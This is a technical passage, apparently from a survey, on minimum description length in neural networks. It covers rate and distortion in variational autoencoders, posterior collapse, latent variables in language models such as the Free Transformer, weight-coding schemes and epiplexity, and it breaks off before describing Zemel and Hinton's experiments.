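Here H is the entropy of the data. The left side holds because knowing the hidden state can't shorten the description of the input by more than I bits. On the right, the rate exceeds the information whenever the prior doesn't match how often the encoder uses each state. Suppose a deterministic encoder turns a binary variable on for a tenth of the inputs, while the prior gives each state a probability of one half. The rate is 1 bit, but the variable carries only 0.47 bits of information. A prior that matches the encoder's actual frequencies removes the excess. *Empirical Variational Autoencoder* (2026) does this for sequences by replacing the usual fixed Gaussian prior with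 a network trained to predict each hidden state from the earlier ones.

### A price on bits

We can change how much the network uses its hidden variables by weighting the rate R by β and minimising D + βR, where D is the distortion. At β = 1 this is the free energy. At β = 4, an extra bit of rate lowers the total only if it reduces the distortion by more than 4 bits. Some researchers also hope that a large β separates the causes of the data, which a later section discusses. Gao and Chaudhari (2020), in *A Free-Energy Principle for Representation Learning*, put the weight on the distortion instead, and prove that the best attainable combinations of rate and distortion form a convex surface, so each extra bit of rate reduces the distortion by no more than the previous bit did.

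Probabilistic PCA, a linear model with Gaussian noise, shows exactly when a hidden variable stops carrying bits. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) presents the variational autoencoder as a nonlinear relative of this model. Suppose the data vary independently along several directions, with variance λ along one of them. One hidden variable describes the position along that direction, and the decoder's noise has variance σ².

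With no information from the hidden variable, the expected squared error along the direction is λ. Spending R bits can reduce it to λ/4^R. Since the distortion is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, the first small fraction of a bit saves λ/σ² times what it costs. Each whole bit then cuts the return to a quarter. Training stops when the return has fallen to β, which happens at

R = ½ log₂(λ/βσ²)

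If λ is no larger than βσ², even the first fraction of a bit isn't worth its price, and the rate is zero.

With σ² = 1, encoding three directions with variances 16, 4 and 1 initially saves 16, 4 and 1 bits of reconstruction per bit carried by the hidden variables. At β = 1, the hidden variables carry 2, 1 and 0 bits about these directions. At β = 4, they carry 1, 0 and 0. For the direction with variance 4, the first bit saves 2.16 bits of reconstruction, which is enough to justify using it when it counts as 1 bit (β = 1) but not when it counts as 4 (β = 4). In this model, the network learns a feature only if the feature saves more reconstruction bits than β times the number of bits needed to encode it.

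The formula contains β and σ² only as a product, so quadrupling the noise variance has the same effect on the code as quadrupling β. Doersch (2016), in *Tutorial on Variational Autoencoders*, notes that variational autoencoders generally have no tuning parameter like the sparsity penalty of a sparse autoencoder. With a Gaussian decoder, though, σ² is a similar parameter unless it is learned from the data.

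### The same total, divided differently

The linear example also shows that we can learn little from the total code length. The table gives the code lengths in bits per input when we record each of the three coordinates to a precision of 0.01.

| σ² | β | Bits for variances 16, 4, 1 | Rate | Distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 26.07 | 29.07 |
| 1 | 4 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 30.40 | 31.40 |
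| 1 | ¼ | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 24.45 | 30.45 |
| ¼ | 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 23.07 | 29.07 |

The first and last rows have the same total, although the hidden variables carry twice as many bits in the last. Both models give the data the same probabilities, but the one in the last row attributes less of the variation to noise and more to the hidden variables. Any σ² up to 1 would give the same total, so training on free energy does not favor any particular division between the two.

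Alemi and colleagues make the same point about networks flexible enough to represent any distribution. At one extreme, the hidden state holds all the information about the data and the decoder unpacks it, so R = H and D = 0. At the other, the decoder models the data by itself and ignores the hidden state, so R = 0 and D = H. Every division of the information between these extremes has the same free energy. Real networks are less flexible, so one division usually gives the lowest free energy, but its position is sensitive to the strengths of the encoder, decoder and prior.

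Alemi and colleagues tested this on data with a single binary cause, which took one of its values 70% of the time. Added noise left each observation with 0.5 nats (0.72 bits) of information about the cause. Ordinary training reproduced the distribution of the data perfectly, with a rate of 0.0002 nats, and dozens of random starting points gave essentially the same result. They then trained the same network to minimise D + |R − 0.5|, which penalises any departure from a rate of 0.5 nats. The network still matched the data, and its hidden states now formed two clusters with about 70% and 30% of the probability, like the true cause. But they took the target of 0.5 from the process that generated the data. Someone working with real data would have to guess the target, which Alemi and colleagues think is usually not hard.

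On handwritten digits, they varied β for a network whose decoder predicts each pixel from earlier ones. Costs are in nats per image:

| β | Rate | Distortion | Total | What the reconstruction keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Nothing (an 8 came back as a 3) |
| 1 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | The digit and the width of its strokes |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | The style of each digit as well |
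| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly every pixel |

The totals in the first two rows differ by only 0.3 nats, although the hidden variables carry no information in one network and up to about 9 bits in the other. At most one of the 12 architectures that Alemi and colleagues tried kept the digit and dropped the detail at β = 1.

They recommend setting β below 1 to make a powerful decoder use its hidden variables. The drawback is a longer total, which the third row of the linear table shows is 1.38 bits more than necessary at β = ¼ and σ² = 1. Lowering σ² to ¼ instead produces the same code without the extra bits. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, favour this alternative for Gaussian decoders because the total remains a valid bound and can still be used to compare models.

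### Decoders that can do without the code

*Posterior collapse* occurs when some or all hidden variables carry no information about the input. The encoder returns the prior for these variables whatever the input is. The coding account predicts that a variable will collapse if encoding it takes more bits than it saves in describing the input, and Hinton and Zemel had already seen spare units switch off in this way. This is probably the account's clearest success. The dispute is about networks in which variables that seem necessary also collapse.

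Early attempts to combine variational autoencoders with autoregressive decoders, mostly for text, usually ended in complete collapse. People blamed the difficulty of training. Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, argued that perfect training would give the same result:

1. The average free energy is at least H plus the variational gap.
2. A sufficiently powerful autoregressive decoder can reach H without the hidden variables.
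3. If the decoder ignores them, the posterior equals the prior. The encoder can match that easily, so there is no gap.
4. If the decoder uses them, the posterior is usually too complicated for the encoder to match, and the gap adds bits.

Without a gap, using the code and ignoring it would do equally well, as in the analysis of flexible networks above. Even a small gap makes ignoring the code better, so the hidden variables should carry only what the decoder can't model by itself.

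Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the decoder only the hidden variables and a small window of nearby pixels from which to predict each pixel, so that information about distant parts of the image had to come through the hidden variables. On handwritten digits, the hidden variables carried 19.2 bits, compared with 37.3 bits with a decoder that predicts every pixel separately. Reconstructions kept the digit's overall shape but sometimes changed local details such as stroke width.

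The results on small colour photographs show more clearly that the content of the code depends on what the decoder can work out by itself. With a larger window, the decoder could supply more of the structure, so the code kept only the rough shape of objects. The code also often left out part of the colour, because neighbouring pixels predict it well. When Chen and colleagues let the decoder see only greyscale versions of those pixels, colour returned to the code.

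The method doesn't guarantee a useful code. On Omniglot, a collection of characters from many alphabets, some reconstructions came out as different characters, because small patches matter more in those images. But on one version of the digits, the windowed decoder needed only 78.53 nats per image with the hidden variables, compared with 87.55 without them.

*Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) describes a design in which even an unlimited decoder should use the hidden variables. A variational autoencoder first describes an auxiliary representation of the data, and an autoregressive decoder then describes the data themselves. By then the message already includes the bits for the hidden variables, so using them can only help the second decoder. This reasoning is sound, but the combined message is never shorter than H, which an unlimited decoder would reach alone.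 The network uses its hidden variables because the design forces it to describe the auxiliary representation with them.

### Collapse with ordinary decoders

Chen and colleagues' argument can't explain every case. Decoders that predict each pixel separately also lose hidden variables, and they have no other way to represent how pixels depend on one another. Dai, Wang and Wipf (2019), in *The Usual Suspects?*, point out that researchers use the same name for at least five things:

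- The network switches off variables that the data don't require, which is harmless.
- Somebody has fixed the noise variance too high.
- The decoder learns its own variance for each output and assigns infinite density to a single training example.
- The decoder is strong enough to do without the code.
- Training gets stuck at a poor solution.

Early in training, the encoder's output carries little information, so the decoder learns to ignore it, and the encoder can then save bits by returning the prior. The usual remedy is to raise β gradually from 0 to 1, so that the objective barely penalizes information in the hidden variables while the decoder learns to use them. Lucas and colleagues found that the variables typically collapse again once β reaches 1, so a bad start can't be the whole explanation.

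Lucas and colleagues showed that in linear networks, the variational bound adds no new collapsed solutions where training can get stuck. The exact probability of the data already has them. The rate term is therefore not to blame in these networks, though many papers blame it because it is zero when the encoder returns the prior. In the proof by Lucas and colleagues, if the decoder's weights for different hidden variables aren't at right angles, a small rotation brings them closer to right angles without changing the probability of the data. The rotation reduces the gap between the bound and the exact probability, so training can always improve on such a solution.

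**Decoder noise.** In the linear case, a collapsed solution is stable when the noise variance σ² is larger than the variance of the directions still to be learned. Lucas and colleagues illustrated this on 1,000 images of digits by fixing σ² at the best value for a model with 50 principal components and then adding more components. The fit improved until about 200 components and then got worse, as we would expect once the remaining directions vary less than the noise. Training that also learns σ² can escape the collapsed solution by lowering the noise while learning better features.

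To see whether this also holds for nonlinear networks, they trained some with 200 hidden variables on images of digits. They counted a variable as collapsed if its rate was below 0.01 nats for at least 99% of the images.

| Noise variance | Collapsed variables | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 90% | 1,450 |
| Fixed at 1 | 27% | 1,022 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 3% | 3,697 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 0% | 38,613 |
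| Learned, starting at 10 | 74% | 1,022 |
| Learned, starting at 1 | 48% | 1,011 |
| Learned, starting at 0.1 | 29% | 1,025 |
| Learned, starting at 0.01 | 23% | 1,031 |

With fixed noise, more variables collapse as σ² increases, as the linear theory predicts. Almost half of the variables had collapsed in the network that described the images best, so the share of collapsed variables is a poor measure of harm. But for the network trained at σ² = 10, adjusting σ² afterwards lowered the free energy only to 1,098, which means that this network had learned worse features.

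The linear theory fits the other results less well. The networks that learned σ² all ended with values between 1.18 and 1.32, but the share of collapsed variables ranged from 23% to 74%, depending on the starting value of σ². On photographs of faces, 2.5% of the variables collapsed with σ² fixed at 1 and 33% with it fixed at 0.1, although the theory predicts more collapse at the larger value. Lucas and colleagues conclude that deep networks have additional poor solutions where training can get stuck.

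Dai and colleagues looked for these poor solutions in autoencoders without a rate term. They trained fully connected networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers on small pictures of clothing. As they added layers, the error on the training images first fell and then rose. A deeper network can represent anything a shallower one can, so the increase must come from training getting stuck in a poor solution. Convolutional networks and networks with skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, followed the same pattern on photographs.

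This leads to collapse through the noise variance, σ². The best σ² for a network is its average squared error, so a network that reconstructs badly learns a high σ², and fewer features then save more bits than they take to encode. Dai and colleagues proved that, for almost any decoder that uses its hidden variables, there is a finite σ² above which complete collapse gives a shorter description. Raising β gradually won't help much, because a variational autoencoder is unlikely to reconstruct better than a plain autoencoder that is already stuck at a high error.

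They have stronger evidence for the first half of this argument than for the second. Reconstruction got worse with depth on several datasets and kinds of network, but they show the accompanying increase in nearly collapsed variables for only three networks, all trained on faces.

A hidden variable is *non-identifiable* if the decoder makes the same prediction whatever the variable's value, so that the data provide no evidence about that value. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that collapse, where the posterior equals the prior, occurs if and only if the hidden variable is non-identifiable. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability that each hidden value gives to the input, so it equals the prior exactly when that probability is the same for every value. In that case, even a perfect encoder would return the prior.

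This is correct, but it comes close to restating what collapse is and doesn't explain why training arrives at such a decoder. The proposed remedy, a decoder built so that its hidden variables are always identifiable, reduced collapse on artificial and real data with the ordinary objective. But an identifiable variable can still carry little information. In the linear model, any nonzero weight makes the hidden variable identifiable, yet with a weight of 0.01 and σ² = 1 it carries only about 0.00007 bits.

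These explanations overlap. In both linear networks and Dai and colleagues' account of deep ones, a variable collapses when it saves fewer bits in describing the data than it takes to encode. The two accounts differ mainly in why the variable saves so little. The first attributes this to a noise setting, and the second to a network that never learned to reconstruct well. Chen and colleagues describe a different situation, in which the decoder can save the same bits without the variable. Learning σ² is a sensible default for Gaussian decoders, but it doesn't prevent collapse when the decoder can model the data without the hidden variables.

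### Hidden variables in language models

Large language models are autoregressive, so they have the kind of decoder that Chen and colleagues warned about. They predict each token (a word or part of a word) well without hidden variables, but several recent designs add them.

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation*, guide a language model with hidden vectors for each text. They fit the distribution of these vectors with fast updates, while the shared weights change slowly. This should also help keep the encoder from lagging behind the decoder early in training. *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) puts a random hidden state inside each layer, with a prior that the network computes from its current activity. With such a prior, a hidden state can have zero rate and still depend on the text, because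 the rate measures only what the prior fails to predict.

In *The Free Transformer*, Fleuret (2025) varied the number of bits available to the hidden variables and examined what they encoded. His motivating example is a model that writes film reviews, some positive and some negative. An ordinary language model never explicitly sets which kind it is writing, so it has to infer this repeatedly from the words it has already produced, and a few ambiguous words can make that inference wrong. A hidden variable could set whether the review is positive or negative at the start.

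During training, the Free Transformer works as follows:

1. The first half of the network's layers processes the text as usual.
2. An extra block, which can see the whole text, returns probabilities for 16 hidden bits at each token.
3. The network draws these bits and feeds them into its middle layer.
4. The second half predicts each token from the text before it and the hidden bits.

To generate text, the network skips the extra block and draws the bits at random, with every combination equally likely. The encoder increases the computation by only about 3% to 4%, because it shares the first half of the decoder's layers and adds just the extra block.

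Fleuret prevents collapse with *free bits*. The training objective penalizes only the part of each token's rate that exceeds a threshold κ. If a hidden variable's rate is below κ, switching the variable off would not reduce the penalty.

Fleuret made each test string from 64 underscores. He replaced eight consecutive underscores, starting at a random position, with a single repeated letter, then gave every character a 1 in 16 chance of becoming an exclamation mark. The model's prompt specified the letter. Fleuret generated several strings from the same hidden bits to see what they had in common.

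| Allowance per token | Allowance for 64 characters | What the hidden bits fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/64 bit | 1 bit | Almost nothing |
| 1/8 bit | 8 bits | The position of the letters |
| 1 bit | 64 bits | The position and the exclamation marks |
| 8 bits | 512 bits | The whole string, but the output was wrong |

Counting the bits explains these results well. The letters can start in 57 places, so their position takes 5.8 bits. The exclamation marks take another 21.6 bits on average. One bit is too few for the position, 8 bits are enough for the position but not for all the marks, and 64 are enough for both. With 512 bits, the encoder can pass on the entire string and the decoder only has to copy it. Random bits then rarely correspond to a valid string, so generation fails. Alemi and colleagues' high-rate networks likewise copied digits almost perfectly but generated poor new ones.

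The bit count doesn't explain why position came first. For an ideal decoder, a hidden bit saves one bit of reconstruction whether it describes the position or the marks. Fleuret's argument suggests that a real network estimates the position imperfectly as it goes along, so knowing it in advance may save more bits than it takes to encode, though the experiment doesn't test this.

Fleuret also trained language models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. With an allowance of 4 bits per token, the encoder learned to pass on the tokens themselves, and benchmark performance collapsed. This fits the same arithmetic, because the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model describes a token in only about 2.6 bits. Allowances of up to 2 bits did not cause this failure.

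For the longest run, on a trillion tokens, Fleuret chose an allowance of half a bit. These are average scores over the last third of training:

| Benchmark | Ordinary model | Free Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 24.5% | 25.6% |
| MBPP (programming) | 39.6% | 42.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 28.0% | 29.6% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 56.7% | 59.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.9% | 73.3% |

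Scores on the other 11 benchmarks hardly changed. Single comparisons of this kind are noisy. In the shorter runs of the larger model, the CommonsenseQA score was 18% lower than the ordinary model's with a quarter of a bit, 26% higher with half a bit and 3% lower with one bit. But Fleuret had chosen half a bit before the longest run, and the gains appeared again in that run.

Shorter descriptions probably don't explain these gains. Among the allowances that worked, larger ones reduced the reconstruction loss by only about 0.01 nats per token, out of roughly 2. Either the hidden variables carried far fewer bits than the allowance, or most of their bits barely reduced the loss. Fleuret examined what the hidden bits encode only for the artificial strings, so it is unknown what they encode in the large models.

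## The cost of describing the network itself

Most of the description lengths so far leave out the bits for the decoder's weights. Hinton and Zemel call these bits "generally very important" but ignore them by assuming unlimited data. That assumption justifies ignoring them for a network of fixed size, but not for one that grows with the data.

### A decoder that memorises

Suppose a decoder stores all 200 of Hinton and Zemel's training images of curves. The code for an image is its position in the list, which takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and the reconstruction is perfect. Hinton and Zemel's four pools of competing units needed 25 bits per image. If we count only the bits for the code and the reconstruction error, the list is by far the better model, even though it captures no structure in the curves and cannot encode new images.

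Counting the weights reverses the result. Each image has 96 pixels, so sending the raw pixels at 8 bits each takes 768 bits. Sending the whole list and then an index for each image takes about 776 bits per image. More data doesn't help, because twice as many images need a list twice as long.

The length of the network's own description can matter even when it adds very little per input. In the earlier example, two networks describe strokes in messages of equal length, but the one whose first variable records whether exactly one stroke is present needs extra decoder weights to compute whether the vertical stroke is present. Because the messages are equally long, those extra weights make that network's total description longer, however many images there are.

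### Sending the weights

A *two-part code* sends the weights first and then the data. The simplest version sends each weight as a 32-bit number, which is wasteful. In an example from *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), a million weights take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as it takes to send the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs without a model.

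Most of those bits are unnecessary, because a small error in a weight hardly changes the predictions. If an error of δ in one weight adds ½nFδ² nats to the description of n inputs, where F measures how sensitive the predictions are to that weight, then rounding the weight to a multiple of Δ adds nFΔ²/24 nats on average. Halving Δ takes one more bit. The total is smallest at Δ = √(12/(nF)), so the best precision takes ½ log₂ n bits per weight, plus a constant. For 50,000 inputs, ½ log₂ n is 7.8 bits, so a million weights would still take about 47 times as many bits as the labels.

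Hinton and van Camp showed that *weight decay*, a standard way to prevent overfitting, is a crude two-part code. It adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Up to a constant, this penalty is the code length of the weights under a Gaussian prior at a fixed precision. Hinton and van Camp called the fixed precision "a terrible waste of bits" because it records unimportant weights as precisely as crucial ones.

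### Noisy weights

Their alternative, now known as a *variational code*, is to send noisy weights with bits-back coding. The total description length is

KL(Q, P) + expected cost of the data when the weights are drawn from Q

where Q is the distribution over the weights after training and P is the prior. Noisier weights take fewer bits. In the earlier example of a Gaussian with mean 1, a standard deviation of 0.1 gave a net length of 3.33 bits, while 0.01 would give 6.64. But noisier weights also make the predictions worse, so training makes a weight precise only if that saves more bits on the data than it takes.

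Hinton and van Camp tested this by training a network to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements of each. They had only 105 training examples for a network with 521 weights. They divided the squared error on new molecules by the error from always guessing the average. This ratio was 0.967 for the network without a penalty, 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay, and 0.286 with noisy weights.

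However, the network with the shortest description was useless, because all its weights were equal except the output bias and it predicted roughly the average for every molecule. Hinton and van Camp called this a "serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of describing weights. To avoid this solution, they multiplied the weights' part of the description length by 0.05 at first and gradually raised the factor to 1. The good result came from a local minimum of the description length, so the experiment is weak evidence that shorter descriptions mean better networks. Researchers later used the same remedy against posterior collapse.

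Their exact formulas covered only networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. Graves removed this restriction in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (2011) by drawing random weights during training. He trained a speech recognition network with 139,536 weights on 3,696 recorded sentences. Describing the weights and the transcriptions together took about 1.5 bits per phoneme, compared with 5.3 if every phoneme had a code of the same length. The error rate on new sentences was 23.8%, compared with 27.1% with ordinary training.

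Graves warns that this total leaves out the software and the prior. If either contains much information about the data, a short description is no longer evidence that the network has learned anything general. For example, if the prior were concentrated on the memorising decoder's weights, describing that decoder would take very few bits.

The variational code has the advantage of giving each weight its own description length. Graves suggests using these lengths to find weights to remove and inputs that matter. In an autoencoder, we could also add up the lengths for the weights leading out of one hidden variable to get the number of bits needed to describe that feature. His experiment didn't do this because it used labelled speech and had no such hidden variables.

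### Training the network twice

A *prequential code* never sends the weights:

1. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same random numbers.
2. The sender codes a first batch of data using the network's predictions, or a uniform code.
3. Both train the network on that batch and end up with identical weights.
4. The sender codes the next batch with the trained network, and the cycle repeats.

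The model cost appears as extra bits on the early batches, when the predictions are still poor. In the earlier example of 10,000 binary digits, a fifth of them 1s, suppose both sides estimate the probability of a 1 by adding one to the number of 1s so far and dividing by the number of digits so far plus two. The message is about 6.6 bits longer than if they had known the true proportion from the start. This is ½ log₂ 10,000, the same as the leading term for one weight in the two-part code.

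The memorising decoder gains nothing from this method. When a new image arrives, it isn't in the list yet, so the sender still has to describe it in full.

Blier and Ollivier compared the codes on image classification. The receiver already has the images, and the sender transmits only their labels, from ten classes. Description lengths are in thousands of bits, and accuracy is on new images:

| Code | MNIST length | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 length | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
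|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, no model | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed network | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 24.1 | 95.5% | 89.0 | 61.6% |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The variational code was almost six times as long as the prequential code on MNIST and twice as long on CIFAR-10, although training had minimised the variational length directly. The two-part lengths count only the weights, so the real totals are longer.

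Blier and Ollivier chose the best network for each code, so the comparison doesn't hold the network fixed. The variational code did best with small networks. The best prequential result on CIFAR-10 came from a much larger network trained with altered copies of the images, so knowledge about images built into the training procedure also shortened the message. But being able to use such a network is itself an advantage of the prequential code.

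Blier and Ollivier call the poor variational results an open problem and suggest several explanations. Training may not find the best distribution over the weights. Even the best one may be far from the true posterior, because the weights are independent under it. This would be a variational gap in the weights, like the one for hidden states. The exact Bayesian code might also be longer than the prequential one. They doubt that the prior is the cause, since several priors gave similar results.

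Prequential coding can be inefficient at first because a large network trained on only a few examples can predict worse than chance. Later predictions must then make up for the extra bits. On CIFAR-10, the best network's predictions were better than uniform from about the 1,000th example, but its total code length didn't fall below that of the uniform code until it had seen 5,000 examples. Using simpler models for the early batches reduced the total from 45,300 to 34,600 bits.

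Blier and Ollivier also tested the variational code on random labels, which ordinary networks can memorise perfectly. The description length approached that of the uniform code, and the weights ended up containing no information. No method could have done much better, because fewer than one in 2^δ of all possible labelings has a description more than δ + 1 bits shorter than the uniform code. Memorisation can therefore be detected from the description length when the weights are counted, but not from training accuracy.

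### From labels to images

These experiments measured supervised networks, so the figures don't apply to networks with hidden variables. A label from ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits, so predicting labels well saves few bits to offset those needed to describe the weights. Images take far more bits, so a decoder can save more.

Townsend and colleagues used a variational autoencoder to compress black-and-white MNIST digits to about 149 bits per image, not counting the model's weights. At a crude precision of 16 bits each, the weights would add 45 bits per image when spread over the 60,000 training images, bringing the total to about 194. The general-purpose compressor bz2 needed about 196, so including the weights would remove nearly all of the learned model's advantage.

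The codes themselves carry over to unsupervised learning. In a variational code, the total description length is the relative entropy between Q and P, counted once, plus the free energy of every input. In a prequential code, the sender describes each batch with an encoder and decoder trained on the earlier batches, and the free energies still add up to a valid description length. With bits-back coding, each batch would need its own chain of images, because the receiver decodes the images in a chain in reverse order but has to train on the earliest batch first.

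The variational code gave poor results for networks with random weights, which shows that minimising a description length directly doesn't guarantee a short one. An ordinary variational autoencoder has fixed weights and random hidden states, so these results don't show that its free energy is a loose bound.

### Measuring what the weights have learned

Total description length mixes the structure a network has learned with the noise it can't predict. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the two. They consider all programs that can generate data and compute their probabilities within a time limit T, and take the program P* that minimises

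|P| + expected value of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the length of the program and X is the whole data set. The *epiplexity* of the data is |P*|, the model cost of the best two-part code within the time limit. The second term for P* is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random.

The time limit matters for data such as the output of a good pseudorandom number generator. A short program with a short seed produces this output, but no fast program can predict it without the seed. Such data have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

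Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from neural networks. The simple method is to take the length of a prequential code and subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the final network. On a graph of training loss, this is the area between the curve and its final level. In the example with binary digits, it is about 6.6 bits. The estimate is heuristic, partly because the difference between two imperfect code lengths isn't a bound.

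Finzi and colleagues' more rigorous method, *requential coding*, trains a student network on data sampled from a series of teacher networks. The sender transmits these samples with relative entropy coding, which takes roughly KL(teacher, student) bits per sample. Any typical sample from the teacher will do, so the sender doesn't have to describe the random details of particular training data. The receiver can rebuild the student exactly without the teachers. *Requential Coding* (2026) puts the computation for measuring the student's description length at about 2.33 times that of ordinary training, if teacher and student have the same architecture. Prequential estimates of description length are usually several times larger than requential ones, but Finzi and colleagues found that the two methods often rank data sets similarly.

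They trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 black or white cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. One rule produced repetitive patterns with little epiplexity or entropy. Another produced apparent randomness, with high entropy and little epiplexity. A third, rule 54, produced moving patterns that collide, with high epiplexity. With models of up to 160 million parameters, web text had more epiplexity than chess games, and small photographs had the least. Over 99% of the information in the photographs was unpredictable detail.

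Measured structure doesn't always grow with computation. On rule 54, epiplexity rose with the computing budget until a network that worked through the intermediate steps became the better choice, then dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think that networks with smaller budgets had to learn shortcuts, such as recognising the moving patterns, while the larger budget let a network apply the simple rule directly. They infer this from the description lengths and didn't look for units that detect such patterns. Epiplexity is a single number for a data set and a time limit, and it doesn't identify individual features or show whether the structure is relevant to a given task.

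Epiplexity also treats the encoder differently from Hinton and Zemel, who don't count its weights. Finzi and colleagues require a program to both generate inputs and compute their probabilities. They point out that a variational autoencoder needs its encoder only for computing probabilities. The encoder would therefore add to the program's length.

*Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyses an approximation to epiplexity that can serve as a training objective. For a fixed total amount of variation, the approximation favours spreading it more evenly over the directions of a representation. This affects how many directions the network uses, but does not determine what each one responds to.

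### Weights that don't need describing

The estimate of ½ log₂ n bits per weight assumes that every weight affects the network's predictions. But in a neural network, many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. If a hidden unit's outgoing weights are zero, for instance, its incoming weights can take any value.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, handle this with *singular learning theory*, which studies models with such redundant parameters. Their two-part code gives a shorter description to predictions that many weight settings produce. They prove that, if the network can represent the true distribution, the code exceeds the ideal length by

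λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where λ, the *learning coefficient*, measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the permitted error gets smaller, and m is a whole number that makes a minor correction. If all d weights matter independently, λ is d/2, which agrees with the earlier estimate. With redundant weights it is smaller.

They estimated a local version of λ for Pythia, a family of language models, by measuring how much the loss rises among random weight settings near the trained ones. They then rounded each model's weights more and more coarsely until its loss had risen by 0.5. Among models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, those with a larger local λ generally needed finer rounding. The relationship was close to linear over much of training (R² = 0.98), though the fit excludes some stages.

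Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model, so this comparison only checks whether two measures of complexity agree. Urdshals and colleagues hope such a measure can separate memorised solutions from general ones, since memorising should use more of the weights. But the measure gives one number for a whole network, so two networks with different features could have the same number.

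### Patterns of active variables

Zhang and Liu (2025) argue in *A Theory of Machine Understanding via the Minimum Description Length Principle* that the shortest code makes a network's hidden states explainable. In their proposed network, the Spectrum VAE, each hidden variable is either zero or active, meaning that its value lies between two fixed limits. They call the set of active variables a *spiking pattern*.

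For each pattern, Zhang and Liu count how many distinct hidden states are needed to keep the reconstruction error within a chosen tolerance. The description length is the logarithm of the sum of these counts over all patterns. A network can shorten it by using fewer patterns, or by making the reconstruction less sensitive to the exact values of the active variables. They conclude that when the description length is at its minimum, each pattern represents one class of data.

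They report no experiments, and their description length leaves out both the weights and the reconstruction errors. Because it leaves out the weights, they need a separate rule against memorisation, so they require that a few patterns account for the training data and that each pattern recur often. They also assume that a network with such patterns will use the same ones for new data.

Even if the conclusion holds, it applies to whole patterns and doesn't determine what each variable represents. Suppose four equally varied classes use two active variables each: cats 1 and 2, dogs 1 and 3, cars 2 and 4, and lorries 3 and 4. Variable 1 is active only for animals. If dogs and cars exchange patterns and the decoder adapts, variable 1 responds to cats and cars instead. The description length stays the same because it doesn't include the decoder's weights.

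## Whether the shortest description singles out the features

Networks trained to describe data briefly sometimes develop hidden variables that people can name, such as the height of one segment of a curve. A common explanation leads from short codes to true causes:

1. Training shortens the description of the data.
2. When the sender codes the hidden variables separately, any redundancy between them makes the description longer, so training removes it.
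3. The data come from independent causes, such as an object's position, size and colour.
4. Each hidden variable therefore comes to stand for one cause.

Researchers call a network *disentangled* if its hidden variables match the causes in this way. Step 1 holds by construction, because free energy is a description length and training reduces it. The other steps hold only under extra conditions.

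### The bits that redundancy takes

Suppose the hidden variables are discrete and together keep all the information in the input. Their joint entropy is then the same however the network divides that information among them. Coding the variables separately takes the sum of their individual entropies, which is never smaller than the joint entropy. The difference measures the redundancy and is zero only for a factorial code. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow called codes that keep the information and minimize this sum *minimum-entropy codes*, and suggested that the brain might look for them. In *Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length*, Zemel and Hinton give the same reason why networks that code each hidden activity separately tend towards factorial codes.

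The earlier example of images with a vertical and a horizontal stroke shows when this works. Suppose each stroke is present in a tenth of the images, independently of the other. Two variables that record the strokes take 0.47 bits each, or 0.94 in all. If the first variable instead records whether exactly one stroke is present, it is on 18% of the time and takes 0.68 bits, which brings the total to 1.15. The shortest code therefore gives each stroke its own variable. In the earlier version, where each stroke was present half the time, the two codes were equally long.

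In Hinton and Zemel's toy problem with two independent halves, each pool of units learned one half, as the argument predicts. But they had chosen a code with two separate pools, and a different code can lead to very different units.

### Coding a bump instead of separate units

In some parts of the brain, many neurons with overlapping preferences represent a quantity together. Zemel and Hinton wanted a network to learn this kind of *population code*, in which the units are highly correlated, by minimising description length. They gave each hidden unit a position in a low-dimensional *implicit space*. For images of a shape, one axis might correspond to size and another to orientation. To describe the hidden activities, the sender finds the fixed-width Gaussian bump in the implicit space that best fits them. The sender transmits the bump's centre, then the difference between each unit's activity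 and the bump's height at that unit's position. The decoder still works from the activities themselves, and the sender transmits the residual as usual.

Training minimises

Σ (b − b̂)²/2V_B + Σ (a − c)²/2V_R

where b is the activity of a hidden unit, b̂ the height of the bump there, a an input value and c its reconstruction. V_B and V_R are fixed variances. The network learns the units' positions as well as its weights. Zemel and Hinton left out the bits for the decoder's weights and for the centre of the bump.

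A small example shows why redundancy no longer matters. Suppose an object is equally likely to be at any of eight positions around a ring, and each of eight units is on for three neighbouring positions. Coding the units separately takes 0.95 bits each, or 7.6 bits in all. Sending the centre of the active group takes 3 bits, the minimum for eight equally likely positions.

Zemel and Hinton ran three experiments on this idea:

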